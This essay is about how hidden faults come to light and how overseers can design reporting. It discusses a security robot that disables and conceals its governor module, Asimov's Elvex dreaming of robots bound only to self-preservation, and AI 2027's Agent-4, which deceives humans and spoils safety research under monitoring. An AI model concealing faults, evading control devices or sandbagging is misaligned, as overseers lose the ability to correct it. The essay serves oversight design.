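In Asimov's *Robot Dreams* (1986), Linda Rash, a new robot psychologist, gives a robot called Elvex a brain of a new design. She consults nobody because she fears somebody would stop her. When Elvex tells her it has been dreaming, she sends for Calvin at once. Calvin says Rash behaved improperly and tells her to work with others from now on, but will not penalise her. This is more lenient than a just culture requires, since Rash kept the design to herself on purpose.

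Elvex answers all of Calvin's questions. In its dream, robots are weary and the only law is that a robot must protect its own existence. A man appears and demands the robots' freedom. When Elvex says that the man was Elvex, Calvin shoots the robot.

Calvin has learned that robots may have a layer of thought that the laws don't control, but she has also destroyed the only robot known to show it. Twice in the same conversation she had ordered Elvex not to move, speak or hear, and it had obeyed. She could have given that order again and studied it further. In her defence, a robot that dreams of having no duty to obey might stop obeying such orders.

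The shooting could discourage later robots from reporting dreams, unless they always had to answer honestly when ordered to. That duty comes from the Second Law, obedience, which was missing from the dream, so Calvin is relying on the constraint she has just found reason to doubt. Quarantine would have been better than destruction, because it would have given the next robot less reason to hide a dream. People can also have reason to hide a fault when no one means to punish them, for example if a technician's report would lead a hospital to scrap its robots and close her department.

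Elvex also reported late. It had dreamed on each of its ten nights, but at first suspected a flaw in its brain and tried to find the flaw on its own. A rule that robots must report a suspected fault before diagnosing it could have brought the report more than a week earlier.

The fault in Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) stays hidden for much longer. A company has rented a security robot to scientists surveying a distant planet. The robot has disabled its governor module, the device that enforces its orders, and has hidden this for more than 35,000 hours, or about four years. It mostly uses its freedom to watch television serials. It expects the company to cut it up for parts if anyone finds out.

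According to SuperSummary's study guide to *All Systems Red*, a scientist called Gurathin discovers the robot's fault and tells the rest of the team. By then the robot has rescued two of them from a large burrowing animal, and somebody is sabotaging the team's equipment. The team keeps working with the robot and doesn't tell the company about the fault. Self-interest is enough to explain their silence, though they may also have become attached to the robot. If they reported the fault, they would lose their best protection, while most of the benefit would go to strangers who rent the company's other robots.

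A reward would probably not persuade people whose lives depend on the robot to report the fault, but the company could find it without their help. Its control system sends commands to the governor module without checking that the module works. When the robot shouts at a scientist, which its rules forbid, the system could order a punishment. If the company then checked whether the punishment was carried out, it would discover that the module was dead.

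Hiding one fault can also make it harder to report another. While reviewing its records, the robot finds that its governor module had received a strange order to abort from an unknown source. It takes the order for a glitch. If it mentioned the order to the scientists, they might ask why it hadn't obeyed.

### Complaints that nobody can act on

People in Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. They complain freely when something goes wrong. Vashti, a lecturer, hears gasping noises in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When the noises continue, she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts personal complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether others have complained, and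 the Mending Apparatus committee refuses to answer.

A complaint about the mending committee therefore has to go through the mending committee, and people with the same problem can't easily find each other. Sub-postmasters who called the Horizon helpline had much the same experience.

The defects continue, but people get used to bad music, mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater, and stop complaining. Anyone counting complaints would conclude that the Machine was improving. Then beds all over the world stop appearing, and people panic. The committee truthfully discloses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and this calms everyone down. A famous lecturer urges his audience to be patient, and they applaud. Some time later the Machine stops for good.

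More reporting would not have saved these people, because nobody alive understood the whole Machine. Continuing to train engineers who could repair the Mending Apparatus might have saved them. Publishing the complaints would have helped less, because although it could have shown people early on that the whole system was failing, they had already abolished the respirators they needed to go outside.

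A real overseer can check for this weakness by following a few reports until somebody repairs the fault. A reply that says only that a complaint has been forwarded should count as a failure. Vashti's friend received no more than that about a noise in her room.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario about the development of AI over the following few years. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-4 does most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American laboratory. The safety team can no longer follow this work unaided and relies on an older model, Agent-3, to help monitor it.

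In September 2027 the team finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deceiving humans. It also does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been spoiling the results. The team tells the company's leaders and asks them to stop using Agent-4 during an investigation. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is about two months behind, so the leaders keep using it.

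The information goes no further until October, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*. Congress demands answers. The White House sets up a committee of government officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the worried researchers brief it fully.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, investigators catch it lying, and the company shuts it down and returns to older models. Both endings follow from the same leak, which gets the evidence past OpenBrain's leaders, but the outcome depends on what the committee decides.

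Some members of that committee had already decided to keep using Agent-4, and they now have a vote on whether that decision was right. An overseer could change this by giving the vote to people from outside the company. The overseer could also decide what evidence is enough to suspend a model before anyone knows how much would be lost by suspending it. A protected channel to the government might have delivered the memo earlier and without informing foreign competitors. It's unclear whether the government would have acted without the public anger the leak caused.

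### What a story is evidence of

An author chose how each of these stories ended. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) objects to people who begin a discussion of advanced AI with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People reason from these stories as if they had happened, even though nobody claims they are true. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one, fill in the details, and try to make it a good story.

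Adding details to a story can make it more convincing, but it also makes the story less likely. Suppose an engineer notices a fault, the engineer tells the safety team, managers ignore it, the engineer leaks a memo, and the government steps in. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Readers who find every step believable may estimate a much higher chance.

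*AI 2027* is a more careful attempt at prediction than the four works of fiction, and its authors ran about 25 exercises in which people acted out possible futures. But it describes one path with a fork near the end. In it, the public learns about the misbehaving AI from an insider, whereas outsiders exposed the agents on the German wiki. An overseer who had prepared only for that scenario might have set up a good whistleblower line but no way to receive tips from outsiders.

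Wei Dai's *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* points out that a story can suggest a possibility the reader had never considered, even if it is no evidence of how often such things happen. Overseers can therefore make a more modest use of stories, as a source of failure modes to check. For example, Forster's novella raises the question of whether a complaint about the repair department can reach anyone outside it. A hospital can answer that from its own procedures, and the answer is just as useful however common the problem is in other hospitals.

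A list of failures drawn from fiction will be lopsided, however, because writers prefer secrets and rebellions. None of these works is about an operator who corrects a slip and doesn't think it worth writing down, which is what the diaries at the Dutch chemical plant mostly described. An overseer should therefore start with failures from real accidents and then add others from stories.

### Predicted and actual whistleblowing

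Readers of a story tend to ask what they would have done in it. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) compared students who imagined a situation with others who were put in it, to test how well people answer that kind of question.

The 149 students in the laboratory, at VU University in Amsterdam, met a stern, formally dressed experimenter who asked each of them for the names of a few fellow students. He said he was studying the effects of isolating people without sight or sound, and had already done this to six people in Rome. He told the students that all six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused to stop when two of them asked. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, and that a university committee was deciding whether to allow it.

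He asked the participant to write a message persuading the named students to volunteer. The message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and not mention the bad effects. He left the participant alone for three minutes to think. Then he took them to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and a pile of forms from the committee, and left for another seven minutes. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously.

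A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of all this. They said what they would do and what an average student at their university would do.

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for an average student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message and reported nothing | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused to write it, without reporting | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
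| Reported the study to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The students overestimated their own willingness to report nearly sevenfold. They were more realistic about other people, but still predicted four times as many reports as the experimenters saw. Nine of the 14 participants who reported had first written the message as instructed, so someone who goes along with a bad instruction may still report it.

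The error would badly mislead anyone designing an oversight arrangement. Suppose five people see a fault and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 64.5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.355⁵, or more than 99%. If each has a 9.4% chance, it is 1 − 0.906⁵, or about 39%. The real chance could be even lower if each person assumes that someone else will report the fault.

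The experiment supports Yudkowsky's objection only indirectly, since it tested imagined behaviour and not the effect of reading fiction. The 9.4% also shouldn't be applied to machine faults, because the participants were students with a few minutes to react to a stranger, and some who refused may have thought that refusing was enough. Obedience also varies a great deal between settings. In an earlier study, *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, and only 30% followed the orders to the end. The gap between prediction and behaviour is more useful, because it is a reason to discount surveys in which nurses or engineers say they would report a fault.

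People also misjudge *why* they would report. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study by Dungan, Young and Waytz of factors associated with whistleblowing at work. Participants expected features of the organisation to matter much more than they seemed to, and were poor at predicting how important loyalty and concern for others were. Staff may therefore give sincere but wrong answers when an overseer asks what would make them speak up.

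### A tabletop exercise on a concealed fault

In a tabletop exercise, people act out their response to an invented event without touching real equipment. This has an advantage over asking them what they would do, because they have to write an actual message to a colleague. The following exercise needs six players and a facilitator, and takes about two hours.

A hospital's delivery robots received a software update on Friday. Since then, they have sometimes left a box of medicine at the wrong ward and recorded it as delivered. Each player gets a card with private information.

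| Role | Private information | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital technician | Three boxes went to the wrong ward. She moved them by hand and logged them as address errors | She skipped the test required after an update |
| Nurse | A box was missing for two hours and a patient got a dose late, without harm | She blames a porter, and didn't record the late dose |
| Engineer at the robot company | Another hospital has described two similar deliveries | His manager wants to send the update to ten more hospitals this week |
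| Manager at the robot company | The contract pays a bonus for a quarter without reported faults | The bonus |
| Hospital safety officer | The fault log has been empty since Friday | None, but she has a backlog of other work |
| Regulator | Nothing, until somebody reports | None |

The players communicate only in writing, and the facilitator keeps a copy of every message. There are five decision points.

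1. The technician finds a fourth box at the wrong ward. She decides whether to tell anyone, and what to say.
2. The engineer decides whether to mention the other hospital's deliveries to his manager or to this hospital.
3. The safety officer asks everyone whether they have noticed anything unusual since the update, and they all reply.
4. A second patient gets a dose late and a relative complains. The manager decides what to tell the hospital and the regulator.
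5. The regulator, who now hears of the relative's complaint, sends the company up to three questions.

The facilitator should mainly record how each fact on the cards passes between players. After every round, the facilitator notes who knows the fact and compares the messages with the cards to see where somebody left it out or softened it. For example, the message "Some boxes were misaddressed" reaches the safety officer but leaves out the fault. The facilitator should also record how many rounds each player waited before passing a fact on, and which question finally got the player to disclose it. Before the exercise starts, each player privately writes down what they expect to do, so that the group can later compare this with what they did.

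Players will probably be more candid than they are at work, because they have no job or bonus to lose. The facilitator can award points for keeping the bonus and deduct them for admitting to the skipped test, but points are a poor substitute for real stakes. Candour in the exercise is therefore weak evidence that the real arrangement works. Silence is stronger evidence that it doesn't, because a fact that goes unreported even when nothing is at stake will probably go unreported on a busy ward too.

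The facilitator can then repeat the exercise with one change and new players, since the first group knows the secret. For example, the hospital might promise not to punish anyone for a skipped test, or the safety officer might ask specifically whether any box had gone to the wrong ward. One run of each version cannot show how often a change would work. If someone discloses the secret in the second run, the hospital can try the same change on a real ward, leave a few harmless boxes in the wrong place, and count how many the staff report.
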